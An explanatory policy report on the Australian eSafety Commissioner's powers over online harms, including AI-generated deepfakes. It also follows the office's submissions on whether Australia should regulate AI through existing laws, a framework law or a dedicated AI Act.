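# The eSafety Commissioner's input to Australia's safe and responsible AI policy

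## What eSafety regulates and how it came to advise on AI policy

The eSafety Commissioner is Australia's regulator for online safety, and "eSafety" refers to both the commissioner and her office. Most of the office's powers come from the Online Safety Act 2021, a federal law that lets it order the removal of harmful online material, enforce safety rules against online companies and make them report on what they are doing. Since 2023 eSafety has also advised government departments, parliamentary committees and the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, on how Australia should regulate artificial intelligence.

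That advice is part of a disagreement over whether Australia should leave harms from AI to its existing regulators and laws, or pass a single AI law for the whole economy with a new regulator to enforce it. eSafety has favoured the first option, arguing largely from what its own powers already allow it to do.

### The office and its commissioner

The *eSafety Commissioner* entry in the Australian Government's directory of government bodies describes the commissioner as an independent statutory office holder. This means an Act of Parliament created the job and the commissioner does not take day-to-day instructions from a minister. The independence has limits, since the government chooses the commissioner and the communications minister writes the Basic Online Safety Expectations, one of the instruments she works with. The office also relies on support from the Australian Communications and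 Media Authority, the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, according to the Australian Government.

Julie Inman Grant, who came to the job from the technology industry, has been commissioner since 2017. Fletcher (2022), then communications minister, announced her second five-year term on 23 January 2022 in *eSafety Commissioner Reappointed*. She is still commissioner in December 2026, and the directory lists her term as ending on 15 January 2027. In October 2026, *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) called her "outgoing" and reported that a committee could replace the single commissioner.

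The office's remit covered only children when it began in 2015, and has since expanded. ZDNet's *Inman Grant's reappointment as eSafety commissioner comes with new powers* explained when the new Act took effect that, before 2022, Inman Grant could order the removal of cyberbullying aimed at children but not adults. The directory now also lists the minimum age for social media among the schemes she runs.

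### Complaints and removal orders

Suppose someone runs an ordinary photograph of a colleague through a "nudify" app, which uses AI to make a fake nude from a clothed picture, and posts the result. Each of eSafety's tools applies to this sexual deepfake at a different stage.

The colleague's first option is to complain to eSafety, which runs four complaints schemes under the Act. They cover cyberbullying of children, cyber-abuse of adults, the sharing of intimate images without consent (which eSafety calls image-based abuse), and illegal or restricted content. The last scheme relies on two legal categories used throughout Australian online safety law. Class 1 material is the most serious, such as child sexual abuse material and material promoting terrorism. Class 2 material is other content the law restricts, mainly pornography.

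The deepfake counts as image-based abuse. eSafety's *Harnessing data and digital technology interim report*, its 2025 submission to the Productivity Commission, states that the office can seek removal of such an image even if it is digitally altered or AI-generated. If the person shown were a child, the image would also be class 1 material. A service that receives a removal order has 24 hours to comply. When the Act took effect, the maximum fine for ignoring an order was A$555,000 for a company and A$111,000 for an individual, according to ZDNet.

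These schemes, which eSafety describes as a "safety net for individuals", operate after the harm has happened. Someone has to make an image and post it, and it has to stay up long enough for the victim or someone else to find it and complain. The schemes deal with one image at a time, and an order to remove an image does not affect the app that made it.

For years eSafety also had no power specifically to have the app removed. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* lists notices against "nudification" apps and websites among the new powers in the government's plan for a digital duty of care. This duty would legally require online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reported that Parliament passed the legislation only on 25 November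 2026. Punishing the person who made and shared the deepfake is mostly a matter for criminal law, which Parliament extended to deepfake image-based abuse in 2024.

### Industry codes and standards

Industry codes and standards are enforceable rules that apply whether or not anyone has complained. They cover eight sections of the online industry, including social media, search engines, app stores, device makers, hosting companies and internet providers. Industry associations draft a code for their section. If eSafety judges that the draft protects the community well enough, it registers the code, which makes it binding. If not, eSafety can ask for a stronger draft or write its own rules for that section, called a standard.

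eSafety does bargain with industry over the codes. In June 2025 Inman Grant agreed to register three codes meant to keep children from seeing pornography and other unsuitable material, but held back five more until industry offered further commitments. Everingham noted in *eSafety Commissioner to register three adult content codes* that the five included the codes covering AI systems. eSafety later registered more codes, with start dates in late 2025 and 2026. Their measures cover children who use generative AI to make sexually explicit images and children who talk to AI companion chatbots.

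Codes and standards are partly preventive, because a company must have its protections running before the colleague's photograph reaches the app. Companies don't need eSafety's approval to launch an AI product, and most of their duties are ongoing, such as regularly testing a model and fixing any problems found. eSafety can also require companies to report on how they comply.

These rules cover deepfakes less than one might expect. Two of the eight original codes and standards contain measures written for generative AI: the search engine code and a standard for a broad range of apps and websites, including ChatGPT and nudify apps. According to *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, eSafety's October 2024 submission to the federal industry department, the standard's specific duties on high-impact generative AI services are meant to stop them producing child sexual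 abuse material and pro-terror material, categories that do not include fake nudes of adults.

The newer codes have affected such services indirectly. On 26 June 2026 eSafety stated that three AI nudifying services had left the Australian market after it took enforcement action (Digital Policy Alert, *eSafety Commissioner issued statement confirming three AI powered nudifying services withdrew*, 2026). eSafety acted under the codes for age-restricted material, and Digital Policy Alert classifies the action as an age verification requirement. The rule that led these services to leave is therefore meant to protect children who might use them. Adults whose photographs were put into the apps also benefited, but only because the companies chose to leave. A service that checked its users' ages properly might have met that particular duty and continued to produce fake nudes of adults.

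### The Basic Online Safety Expectations

In the Basic Online Safety Expectations, the communications minister sets out what the government expects of social media, messaging and gaming services and of other apps and websites. In May 2024 the minister added expectations about generative AI. Services with generative AI features should now build safety into the design and upkeep of those features, and act in advance to minimise their use for producing unlawful or harmful material. A company that lets its image generator make fake nudes from photographs of real people does not meet these expectations.

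eSafety can issue a notice requiring a company to report on how it is meeting the expectations, and it can publish what it learns. It can't use the expectations to order a company to change an image generator. The expectations address how a service is designed before release, but the reports describe services already in use.

By October 2024 eSafety had issued 27 such notices. It used some to ask how companies use AI for protection, such as detecting child sexual abuse material and grooming, and others to ask about the risks of AI, such as recommender systems that amplify harmful content. In July 2024 eight providers received the first "periodic" notices, which require them to report every six months for two years on child sexual exploitation and on the sexual extortion of children and adults. These notices include specific questions for providers that offer generative AI.

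The findings have reflected poorly on the companies. In March 2025, eSafety published a summary disclosing that Google's Gemini was already receiving user reports of suspected AI-generated terrorist and violent extremist material. Inman Grant later told senators, in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, that eight of the world's largest technology companies were continually failing to keep predators from using all of their services.

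Still, a reporting power depends on what companies choose to reveal, and Inman Grant has come to regard this as a serious weakness. In a statement marking ten years in the role, she called for regulators to have the technical skill and legal power to examine platforms and AI systems independently, because company policies and assurances can't show whether safeguards work. Telecompaper reported her remarks in *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

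### Safety by Design

Safety by Design is eSafety's voluntary programme for persuading technology companies to assess how people might misuse a product, design it to prevent that misuse and keep monitoring it after launch. It acts earlier than eSafety's other tools. Before releasing an image model, for example, a developer who followed it would check whether a user could upload a stranger's photograph and get back a nude, and would block that. But the people who build nudify apps are the least likely to sign up, because they design their apps for this misuse.

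Safety by Design is voluntary, but parts of it have become law. eSafety told the Productivity Commission that many of the codes and standards it has registered already incorporate the programme.

### Why the law ignores how an image was made

The four complaints schemes needed no amendment when image generators appeared, because the Act is technology-neutral. It defines the material it covers by what the material shows and does, not by how it was made. If a picture meets the definition of an intimate image shared without consent, eSafety can act on it whether it came from a hidden camera, photo-editing software or an AI model. The same applies to class 1 and class 2 material. This is a large practical advantage for the colleague in the example, who doesn't have to prove that the picture is fake or which tool made it.

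eSafety traces the principle to 2018, when Lynelle Briggs carried out the first statutory review of the office's earlier legislation, the Enhancing Online Safety Act 2015. The review pointed to the need for rules that are neutral as to technology, platform, service, distribution and device. This was some years before the public could make a convincing fake from a typed sentence, so the principle got a fair test from a technology that its author had little chance to plan for. On the narrow question of removing images, it passed.

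eSafety acknowledged in 2024 that the risks of AI-generated material had "necessitated specific requirements" for AI features in some codes and standards. The Act is technology-neutral, but the detailed rules under it address AI specifically where the Act's general terms were not precise enough.

eSafety deals with abuse and harmful content online. When a bank's algorithm wrongly rejects a loan application, there is no image to remove, so eSafety's success with deepfakes is little evidence of whether another regulator has the powers to deal with the bank.

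### Speaking with three other regulators

eSafety has often given its advice on AI together with others, through the Digital Platform Regulators Forum, or DP-REG. Four regulators founded it in March 2022: eSafety, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (which handles privacy), the Australian Communications and Media Authority, and the country's competition and consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission. The forum is a place for them to share information and work together on digital platforms and on AI where it crosses their boundaries. Each keeps its own powers.

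The deepfake shows why the four regulators would want to make a joint submission. The posted image falls under eSafety, but the app's use of the colleague's photograph may be a privacy question, and the competition and consumer regulator could take an interest if the app's makers advertised it deceptively. Without a joint submission, a government department asking how to regulate AI would get four partial answers. A joint submission also lets the regulators argue together for working through existing bodies. Their argument deserves to be considered on its merits, but they have an interest in the outcome, because each would have to share responsibilities with a new AI regulator.

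### The consultations, 2023 to 2025

eSafety had been making submissions on neighbouring subjects for years, including privacy, cybercrime and social media. The first to name AI in their titles date from July 2023, going by the list in eSafety's *Submissions*. By 2026 the government's own position had moved: iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech* appeared alongside another headline, "Gov proposes AI safety regulator". These are the main consultations and inquiries in between, under the dates that eSafety gives for its submissions.

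| Date | Consultation or inquiry | Run by | How eSafety answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Generative AI in education | House Standing Committee on Employment, Education and Training | Alone |
| July 2023 | *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* discussion paper | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Jointly, through DP-REG |
| October 2023 | Artificial intelligence in New South Wales | Parliament of New South Wales | Alone |
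| July 2024 | Statutory review of the Online Safety Act, with generative AI in its terms of reference | Federal communications department | Alone |
| August 2024 | Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Bill | Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee | Alone |
| October 2024 | Mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Alone, and jointly through DP-REG |
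| September 2025 | *Harnessing data and digital technology* interim report | Productivity Commission | Alone, and jointly through DP-REG |

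## The 2023 consultation: use existing law first

On 1 June 2023 the Department of Industry released *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, a 42-page discussion paper on whether the country's laws were ready for AI. Australia had no law specific to AI. It had general laws on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and online safety, separate rules for sectors such as medicines and cars, and voluntary AI ethics principles. In his launch statement, *Safe and responsible AI*, Minister Husic said it was appropriate to consider whether the existing mechanisms were "fit for purpose".

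### What the department asked

The department asked the public 20 questions, which the law firm Cornwalls reproduced in *Mind the Gap*. The second question, about AI risks that Australia's existing regulation did not cover, was the most important for eSafety. The department also asked when general rules work better than technology-specific ones, whether Australia should ban some uses of AI outright, and whether duties on AI companies should be voluntary or compulsory. It sketched a risk-based scheme in which riskier systems would face heavier requirements, such as impact assessments and human oversight. In its summary of the paper, the Australian Government excluded the labour market, national security, intellectual property and purely military uses.

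The department leaned towards using existing law from the outset. Its "starting point", quoted in Cyber Daily's *Australian government releases discussion paper on the responsible use of AI* (2023), was to understand how far current frameworks, including online safety law, already provided safeguards. Before eSafety had responded to the consultation, the department was already using eSafety's powers as an example of existing law that applied to AI. According to Gizmodo Australia's *Your 5-Minute Explainer on the Challenges (and Solutions)* (2023), it noted that eSafety could already have child sexual exploitation material and non-consensual images removed when someone had made them with AI.

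### Four regulators, one order of steps

eSafety answered through DP-REG, in a joint submission dated 26 July 2023 and signed by the heads of all four regulators. Its general positions therefore belong to the privacy, competition and communications regulators as much as to eSafety.

The regulators' main recommendation was that the government should first work out what existing frameworks already covered, then consider strengthening them where it found gaps, including through reforms already in progress. DP-REG advised considering "a separate regime specific to this technology" only after those steps.

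This approach doesn't rule out an AI law, but it would delay one until the government had finished strengthening existing laws. The regulators didn't say how to judge when that work was finished. In mid-2023 it still included an overhaul of the Privacy Act, new powers over misinformation, a possible ban on unfair trading practices and a review of the Online Safety Act. Completing all of it could have taken years.

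The regulators argued most fully for using existing law first when they discussed the Privacy Act. That Act sets out general principles for handling personal information and, like the Online Safety Act, is technology-neutral. Companies can adapt the principles to their size and business, and the principles stay relevant as technology changes. The privacy regulator had already used them to write guidance on data analytics, even though how organisations produce and use data had changed greatly since the principles began. Detailed, technology-specific rules are rigid and may accidentally leave out organisations that lawmakers meant to cover.

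That is a good argument against a badly drafted AI law, but a weaker one against AI laws in general, because Parliament could also write an AI Act in broad principles. The regulators did not reject specific rules altogether. They pointed out that the Privacy Act lets codes add detail where general principles are too vague. Industry codes under the Online Safety Act work in roughly the same way.

They also acknowledged gaps in existing law. No specific law required digital platforms to identify and block scams, and the code on disinformation was voluntary. If competing companies' pricing algorithms each learned to keep prices high, the result would probably be legal. Regulators already had trouble getting access to algorithms and code that companies might store overseas.

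For several of these gaps, the regulators proposed a reform that one of them already wanted. The competition regulator had recommended the ban on unfair trading practices and new duties for platforms to address scams in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out. This supports the regulators' view that many harms from AI are old harms made worse, but it also means they had a reason to see AI as another argument for their existing plans. They had no reform to offer for algorithmic price-fixing, the sort of problem their approach could easily leave until last.

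### What the online safety law could reach

The online safety part of the submission named three ways people could misuse generative AI:

- making realistic synthetic images of child sexual abuse
- making deepfake videos that show people in sexual situations without their consent, or doing other things that never happened
- producing large amounts of convincing material to bully, abuse or manipulate someone, including to groom children or set off a "pile-on" against a victim

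The regulators said that eSafety's complaints schemes covered AI-generated text and audio as well as images, if the material met the Act's definitions. This works well for the first harm and for sexual deepfakes. It works less well for a fake video of someone doing something embarrassing but not sexual, which the schemes cover only if it amounts to cyberbullying or cyber-abuse. The third harm is even harder to address because its danger comes partly from volume. The schemes assess material against a definition, so it is not obvious how they would deal with a thousand messages that are each just mild enough to fall outside it.

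By then, eSafety had barely applied its tools for regulating companies' systems to generative AI. It had issued 13 reporting notices under the Basic Online Safety Expectations since August 2022, and every one included questions about companies' use of AI to detect illegal material. eSafety said it "could" ask companies in future how they kept their own generative AI safe. The five industry codes it had registered in June 2023 were not yet in force, and the submission mentioned AI in connection with them only as a way to detect known child abuse and pro-terror material.

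For advice on building AI systems, the regulators turned to Safety by Design. Drawing on eSafety's recent consultations with experts, they suggested six measures:

1. Train systems on high-quality data from which developers have removed illegal and harmful material.
2. Have policies and processes that stop users from generating harmful content.
3. Use watermarks and detection tools to identify AI-generated material.
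4. Evaluate features for risks to different groups of users.
5. Give people clear ways to report problems, with a set process for sorting and escalating reports.
6. Publish system and model cards, which are documents describing how an AI system works, to help regulators, researchers and the public understand it.

The first of these shows why timing matters, since a developer can only keep child abuse images out of a training set before training the model.

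### The gap before release

In paragraph 4.64, the regulators acknowledged that eSafety could not enforce anything on this list through Safety by Design. They wrote that eSafety had "somewhat limited ability" to make companies reduce risks during development, "when many important safety decisions are made", because its powers generally applied only once a technology was available to Australians. They asked the government to consider whether it needed ex ante oversight, meaning rules that apply before a product is released.

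The request is in some tension with the advice to use existing law first, but doesn't contradict it. Paragraph 4.64 identifies a gap in existing law, and the next step in the regulators' sequence is to strengthen that law. The submission mentioned the coming independent review of the Online Safety Act, a suitable occasion to do so. Parliament could have given eSafety power over how companies develop AI products without creating an AI regulator.

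A single AI model can raise concerns for all four regulators. If a company were about to release a general-purpose chatbot, eSafety would want to know whether it can produce abuse material, the privacy regulator what personal data went into it, and the competition and consumer regulator whether it misleads customers. The regulators can divide this work by type of harm after release, but before release they would all be checking the same product and development decisions under separate laws, and their checks could easily overlap or conflict. A shared set of pre-release duties would avoid that, but it would closely resemble the separate AI regime that the regulators wanted the government to consider last.

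They didn't say which law should contain the new oversight or who should run it. They didn't press the point afterwards either. In September, DP-REG (2023) published a short summary of the submission that repeated the preference for existing frameworks but left out the request for ex ante oversight.

Others in the consultation gave the idea more prominence. ADM+S, an academic research centre on automated decision-making, listed ex ante duties among the main points of its *Submission in response to the Discussion Paper on Safe and Responsible AI* (2023). It wanted developers to be required to identify and address risks during design, before a system affected anyone.

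### Rewriting the search engine code

While the department was collecting responses, eSafety was already adapting an existing rule to generative AI. Industry associations had drafted a code for search engines, mainly to keep illegal and seriously harmful material out of results. Search companies then began adding generative AI. Microsoft confirmed on 14 March 2023 that its new Bing ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, so a search engine could now write answers as well as find pages. eSafety held off registering the code and asked the associations to redraft it to cover generative AI features.

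eSafety registered the new version on 12 September 2023, and it took effect on 12 March 2024. The five codes that eSafety had accepted in June took effect on 16 December 2023, so search engines came under their code less than three months later than those sections of the industry came under theirs. For a binding rule about a brand-new technology, this is quick. An AI Act could hardly have matched it, since the government had not even decided by then whether it wanted one.

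The code took effect almost exactly a year after Microsoft's announcement about GPT-4, and people had been using AI search in the meantime. The redraft was a reaction to changes that search companies had already begun, which is the weakness that paragraph 4.64 describes.

eSafety was also lucky with the timing. The search code was still a draft, so it could refuse to register it until industry dealt with AI. And the new code applied only to search engines. Standalone chatbots and image generators had to wait for one of the two standards that eSafety had decided to write itself, and in January 2024 the government still described both as under development.

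Some groups objected to this way of making rules. Reset Tech Australia, a technology policy group, urged the government in its *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023) to avoid both voluntary models and "co-regulatory" ones, in which industry and a regulator make rules together, because it considered them ineffective. The online safety codes give this view some support. Of eight industry drafts, eSafety accepted five in June 2023, rejected two and sent the search code back. A regulator that can refuse a weak draft is much better than pure self-regulation, but three failures out of eight suggest that industry's first drafts were often too weak.

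In *Submission*, written for the campaign group Digital Rights Watch, Floreani (2023) wanted the government to prioritise reforming an existing law, the Privacy Act. The group was closer to the regulators on this point, but it also generally opposed voluntary codes, thought the department's risk scheme too crude, and called for an outright ban on real-time facial recognition.

### From possible harms to reported ones

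In August 2023 eSafety published a position statement on generative AI, this time in its own name. It covered how developers build and release these systems, how people use and misuse them, and how the Online Safety Act applies. It also set out Safety by Design measures that companies could adopt immediately.

The main new material was evidence from complaints, whereas in July the regulators had described what people could do with generative AI. In *New industry recommendations to curb harms of generative AI*, the release that accompanied the statement, eSafety warned that its investigators were already receiving reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material and deepfakes. Inman Grant added that the first reports of sexually explicit content generated by students had arrived that month. Her announcement gave no figures, so it shows that the problem had started but gives little indication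 of its size. She also warned that harms would "only get worse" if companies did not build in safeguards from the outset, but the measures eSafety was recommending were still voluntary.

eSafety contributed to two parliamentary inquiries in the same period. For the federal inquiry into generative AI in education, it made a submission in July 2023 on the online safety issues that the technology raised in schools, a few weeks before the first reports about students came in.

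eSafety responded to the New South Wales inquiry in October with a short letter, *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023). In it, Inman Grant referred the committee to the position statement, the education submission and the joint DP-REG submission. She made no recommendations on how the state should regulate AI, and didn't raise ex ante oversight again.

### The government's interim response

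The government replied to the consultation on 17 January 2024. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said the consultation had received more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals. Almost all the submissions called for some action on harms from AI, but they differed on what it should be. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) reported that industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI Act.

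The four regulators were closer to industry on which laws to use, but they had also asked the government to consider action before release, which academics were demanding.

The government agreed with the regulators about the gap, concluding that existing laws "do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur". This applied the point in paragraph 4.64 about online safety to the whole economy. Many other submissions had made the same point, so the conclusion can't be credited to the regulators alone. But it must have helped that a regulator with unusually broad powers over online content had admitted that it could mostly use them only after harm had occurred.

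Much of the rest also matched their advice. The government promised to continue work on privacy reform, new misinformation powers, stronger competition and consumer laws for digital platforms, and the review of the Online Safety Act. It counted eSafety's codes and forthcoming standards among the work already helping to prevent harm. It also said it would build on existing requirements in any high-risk setting that already had mandatory guardrails.

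The regulators had wanted the government to consider a separate regime only after looking at how to strengthen existing laws, but the government decided to do both at once. Alongside reforms to existing laws, it would consult on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, covering testing, transparency and accountability. It was open to putting these in either amended laws or "a new dedicated legislative framework". It reasoned that the speed and scale of AI made harms worse, and sometimes irreversible, so a response specific to AI might be necessary.

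It was unclear how much the guardrails would help eSafety. The government meant them for "legitimate" uses of AI in high-risk settings, and its discussion paper had given robot surgery and self-driving cars as examples. An app built to make fake nudes is unlikely to fit that description. A general-purpose image model that people misuse to make them comes closer, and the government said it needed to consider specific obligations for such models.

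In the meantime, the government offered mostly voluntary measures, although submitters had broadly agreed that voluntary commitments were insufficient for systems that could cause harm. The National AI Centre would work with industry on a voluntary safety standard, the department would look into voluntary labelling and watermarking of AI-generated material, and a temporary expert group would advise on the guardrails. The law firm King & Wood Mallesons' *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI* described the government as "inching towards" safe and responsible AI. As the firm read it, the government had decided to regulate AI but would consult further before deciding whether to amend existing laws or take another approach.

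## The 2024 guardrails proposal: a framework law or an AI Act

In September 2024 the government published the guardrails proposal it had promised in January. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) has the same title as the 2023 discussion paper but is a separate proposals paper. The department proposed a test for "high-risk" AI and ten mandatory duties for companies that develop or use it. It also offered three ways to put the duties into law, and eSafety disagreed with many of the groups that wanted stricter rules over which option to choose.

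### Which AI would be high-risk

The department proposed to treat all general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, as high-risk, because nobody can foresee everything people will do with them. For other systems, companies would judge the intended and foreseeable uses against six principles. Five of them name a kind of harm:

- (a) harm to a person's human rights
- (b) harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety
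- (c) adverse legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on a person
- (d) harm to groups of people or to the collective rights of cultural groups
- (e) harm to the wider economy, society, environment or rule of law

Under principle (f), companies would then consider how severe and widespread the harm could be. In the department's examples, software that uses a CV to decide whether someone is suitable for a job would be high-risk, while software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not.

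### The ten guardrails

The duties would apply to developers, who build or adapt AI, and to deployers, who use it to provide a product or service. In brief, they would have to:

1. Publish an accountability process, with clear roles and a plan for complying with the rules.
2. Identify and reduce risks.
3. Protect their systems and check the quality and origin of their data.
4. Test systems before release and monitor them afterwards.
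5. Make sure humans can oversee a system and intervene.
6. Tell people when AI is involved in a decision, a conversation or a piece of content.
7. Give people a way to challenge how AI has affected them.
8. Share information about risks with other companies in the supply chain.
9. Keep records so that outsiders can check compliance.
10. Carry out a "conformity assessment" to certify that they comply.

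Several of these guardrails are ex ante rules of the kind eSafety lacked. Under guardrail 3, developers could not train a model on child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, a measure the four regulators had suggested in 2023 but could not enforce. Under guardrail 10, a company would need to finish its assessment before putting a high-risk system on the market. The department was open to letting developers assess their own systems, which would make this a much weaker check.

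### Three ways to legislate

Option 1 was to amend existing laws one at a time. The department expected this to be slow and patchy because some regulators might lack the money, the skills or the inclination to make AI a priority.

Under option 2, the framework approach, one new law would define high-risk AI and set out the guardrails, but companies would not have to follow them until Parliament amended other laws to refer to them. If Parliament amended the Online Safety Act this way, for example, eSafety would enforce the guardrails against online services, using its existing penalties.

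Option 3 was an AI-specific Act. Its duties would bind companies across the economy without relying on other laws, and an independent AI regulator would enforce them where no existing regulator did. The AI regulator could be a new body or an existing one with a larger remit.

The choice between a framework law and an AI Act matters most for companies that build AI models. Many existing laws apply to the business that uses a product, not the one that developed its technology. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources warned that guardrails under option 2 would apply only where the laws that adopted them apply, and so might not cover developers. An AI-specific Act could cover developers directly.

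### eSafety on the principles

In its October submission, eSafety broadly supported the principles but worried that such general wording would miss harms specific to online safety. It thought "physical or mental" described health and safety too narrowly, and wanted to add psychological and emotional safety. Its examples were abusers who use AI to control a partner, and simulated assaults in immersive virtual environments. The change may be smaller than it sounds, since harm to "mental health or safety" already covers much psychological harm. It would matter most for people who have been frightened or controlled by an abuser but not made ill.

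The "nudify" example is more persuasive. The department had listed deepfakes and synthetic child abuse material among the harms to society, under principle (e). eSafety wanted nudify services assessed under principles (a), (b) and (c) as well, as a serious risk to the rights and safety of individuals. This correction is sensible because a nudify app with a few hundred users can devastate the people in the photographs but has little effect on Australian society, so a company that considered only principle (e) could decide that its app was not high-risk.

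But a high-risk label may not achieve much here, because testing and record-keeping make sense for a useful product that might go wrong, and a nudify app does its damage when it works as intended. The department had asked whether Australia should ban some uses of AI outright. eSafety did not address the question, although a ban would have suited nudify services better than any of the ten guardrails.

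### Guardrails that eSafety already had

eSafety then argued that it already enforced guardrails of its own. Apart from the search engine code, its main example was the standard for designated internet services, the Online Safety Act's catch-all category for apps and websites that don't belong to another section of the industry. eSafety registered the standard in June 2024 and expected it to take effect that December.

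The standard places specific duties on platforms that distribute open-source AI models and on "high impact" generative AI services. A service is high impact if there is a real risk that it will generate pornography, or material too extreme to be classified in Australia. This definition covers more material than the AI-specific duty does. A nudify app can qualify because it makes pornography, but the duty concerns only the child sexual abuse and pro-terror material it might also make.

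eSafety matched this standard and its other tools to particular guardrails:

| Existing rule | What it asks of companies | Guardrails eSafety matched | Where the match is partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine code | Keep class 1 material out of AI search results, limit access to synthetic material, and tell users when they are dealing with AI | 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9 | It covers only search engines. eSafety can demand a compliance report, but guardrail 9 would require technical records over a system's whole life |
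| Designated internet services standard | Stop high-impact generative AI from producing child sexual abuse and pro-terror material, and keep testing models | 4 | Guardrail 4 covers performance in general, including whether a system works equally well for different groups |
| Basic Online Safety Expectations | Build safety into generative AI features and act early to minimise harmful use | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | eSafety can demand reports but cannot order a company to meet the Expectations |
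| Transparency notices under the Expectations | Report to eSafety on safety measures, including how companies use AI | 8 | Guardrail 8 is mainly about companies informing each other, not a regulator |

eSafety offered no match for guardrails 5, 7 or 10. Guardrail 10 is the most important omission, because conformity assessment is the formal check before release, where eSafety's powers were weakest.

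Even so, eSafety was further along than most regulators in applying existing law to AI. The department used the search engine code and the new standard as a case study of this, while observing that many other regulators were still working out how their laws applied. That is a good reason to let eSafety keep its rules, but also a reason to doubt that other regulators could all apply existing law in the same way.

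### The case against an AI-specific Act

eSafety's objections to option 3 were practical. If Parliament passed a law for AI, it might need another for each new technology, and a law tied to one technology could fall behind. An independent AI regulator might enforce guardrails that duplicated eSafety's. eSafety also expected confusion among consumers and businesses, and a heavier regulatory burden.

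DP-REG's joint submission made much the same case. It also argued that consumers could find an AI regulator hard to use, since people disadvantaged by an AI-assisted decision might not realise they could complain, or know how to. The department had emphasised transparency, governance and accountability. DP-REG considered accountability the most important because the other two would do much less for public trust without it.

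Both submissions supported option 2 "in principle", on the same conditions. The regulators wanted the framework to have broad common definitions, a clear scope and guidance on the powers available to them. They also wanted it to reduce the burden on companies and the barriers to sharing information between regulators. They asked for better technical skills, and for coordination to direct each complaint to the right regulator. DP-REG pointed to its British counterpart, which has its own chief executive and staff, as an example of what coordination could achieve.

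The remaining condition was that each regulator should enforce the guardrails through its own "distinct lens", using its knowledge of the harms in its field. This condition was third in the joint list, but eSafety put it first in its own. eSafety also warned against separating AI from the rest of a regulator's work, and wanted each regulator's own legislation to remain the main source of its powers. It did see a benefit in a framework law, which could make the definitions in eSafety's codes, standards and Expectations more consistent.

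### Where the objections are weak

The argument about the pace of change is the weakest of these. eSafety's standard contains duties specific to generative AI, and eSafety presented it as a success. An AI Act could likewise leave the detail to codes and standards, which are easier to change. A framework law would also have to define AI and high-risk uses, so it could become outdated in much the same way.

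Duplication is a more serious concern, but the department had already suggested a remedy. Under option 3, an existing law could take precedence wherever it met or exceeded the standard in the AI Act. This approach was modelled on a Canadian bill that excluded medical devices because other legislation already regulated them. Neither eSafety nor DP-REG explained why such carve-outs would fail.

They could reasonably have argued that a carve-out would only be partial, because eSafety's rules match the guardrails only in part. eSafety might check whether a chatbot produces child abuse material while the AI regulator checked the rest of its testing, so the developer would answer to two regulators for the same model. Under option 2, though, the developer of a general-purpose model could have to answer to all four members of DP-REG and other regulators.

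The point about complaints doesn't clearly favour option 2 either. Guardrail 6 would require companies to tell people when AI had informed a decision about them, whichever option the government chose. Someone who had been told this might find a single AI regulator easier to approach than several existing ones. DP-REG's request for a way to allocate complaints suggests that people would struggle to find the right regulator under option 2 too.

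The biggest difficulty is coverage, because online safety law does not apply to an algorithm that rejects a job applicant, refuses a loan or misreads a scan. Employment, credit and health all appear in the department's summary of the uses that the EU and Canada regard as high-risk. The department noted that financial companies already have duties that support the safe use of AI, and that medical devices have to meet safety rules before sale. Hiring looks harder to cover, because many existing laws assume that a human makes the decision, and the bodies responsible for workplace and discrimination law are not members of DP-REG. A framework law would help a rejected applicant only if Parliament also amended the laws those bodies apply.

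The regulators also seem to have dropped their best argument from 2023, when they asked the government to consider oversight before release. In 2024 they preferred an option that, according to the department, might not cover developers, and they did not mention this limit. Parliament could solve the problem for eSafety by extending the Online Safety Act, whose statutory review was due to report by 31 October 2024. Every other regulator with the same gap would have needed its own amendment.

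### Consumer groups and industry

ACCAN, which represents Australia's phone and internet customers, took the opposing view. ACCAN's *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) supported option 3 as a default baseline for government and business, with extra rules for particular fields where necessary. ACCAN also wanted an independent regulator with enough resources to enforce the guardrails. Many of the people ACCAN speaks for are also people eSafety protects, so the disagreement did not simply set consumers and regulators against industry.

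The think tank Per Capita wanted an "AI Commissioner" to regulate AI across the whole economy under an Australian AI Act. In its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), Per Capita asked for lists of high-risk, medium-risk and low-risk activities so that companies would know how their activities were classified. It also asked how the rules would treat AI products already on the market. Lists would give companies more certainty than principles, but they would need frequent updating, so eSafety's concern about keeping pace has some merit here.

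The technology industry preferred the same option as the regulators, though for its own reasons. The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) called option 3 too heavy-handed. Like eSafety, the association feared that every technology would get a separate law, with a "Quantum Act" possibly next. It claimed that the EU AI Act defined AI so loosely that the definition could cover Excel's auto-sum function, and that the Act's threshold for the riskiest models relied on computing power, a poor measure of danger that could soon be obsolete.

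These are fair warnings about how to draft an AI Act. The association also suggested that option 3 might override existing laws, including the new criminal offences for deepfake pornography. This was less convincing, because the department had said that the guardrails would not replace existing obligations.

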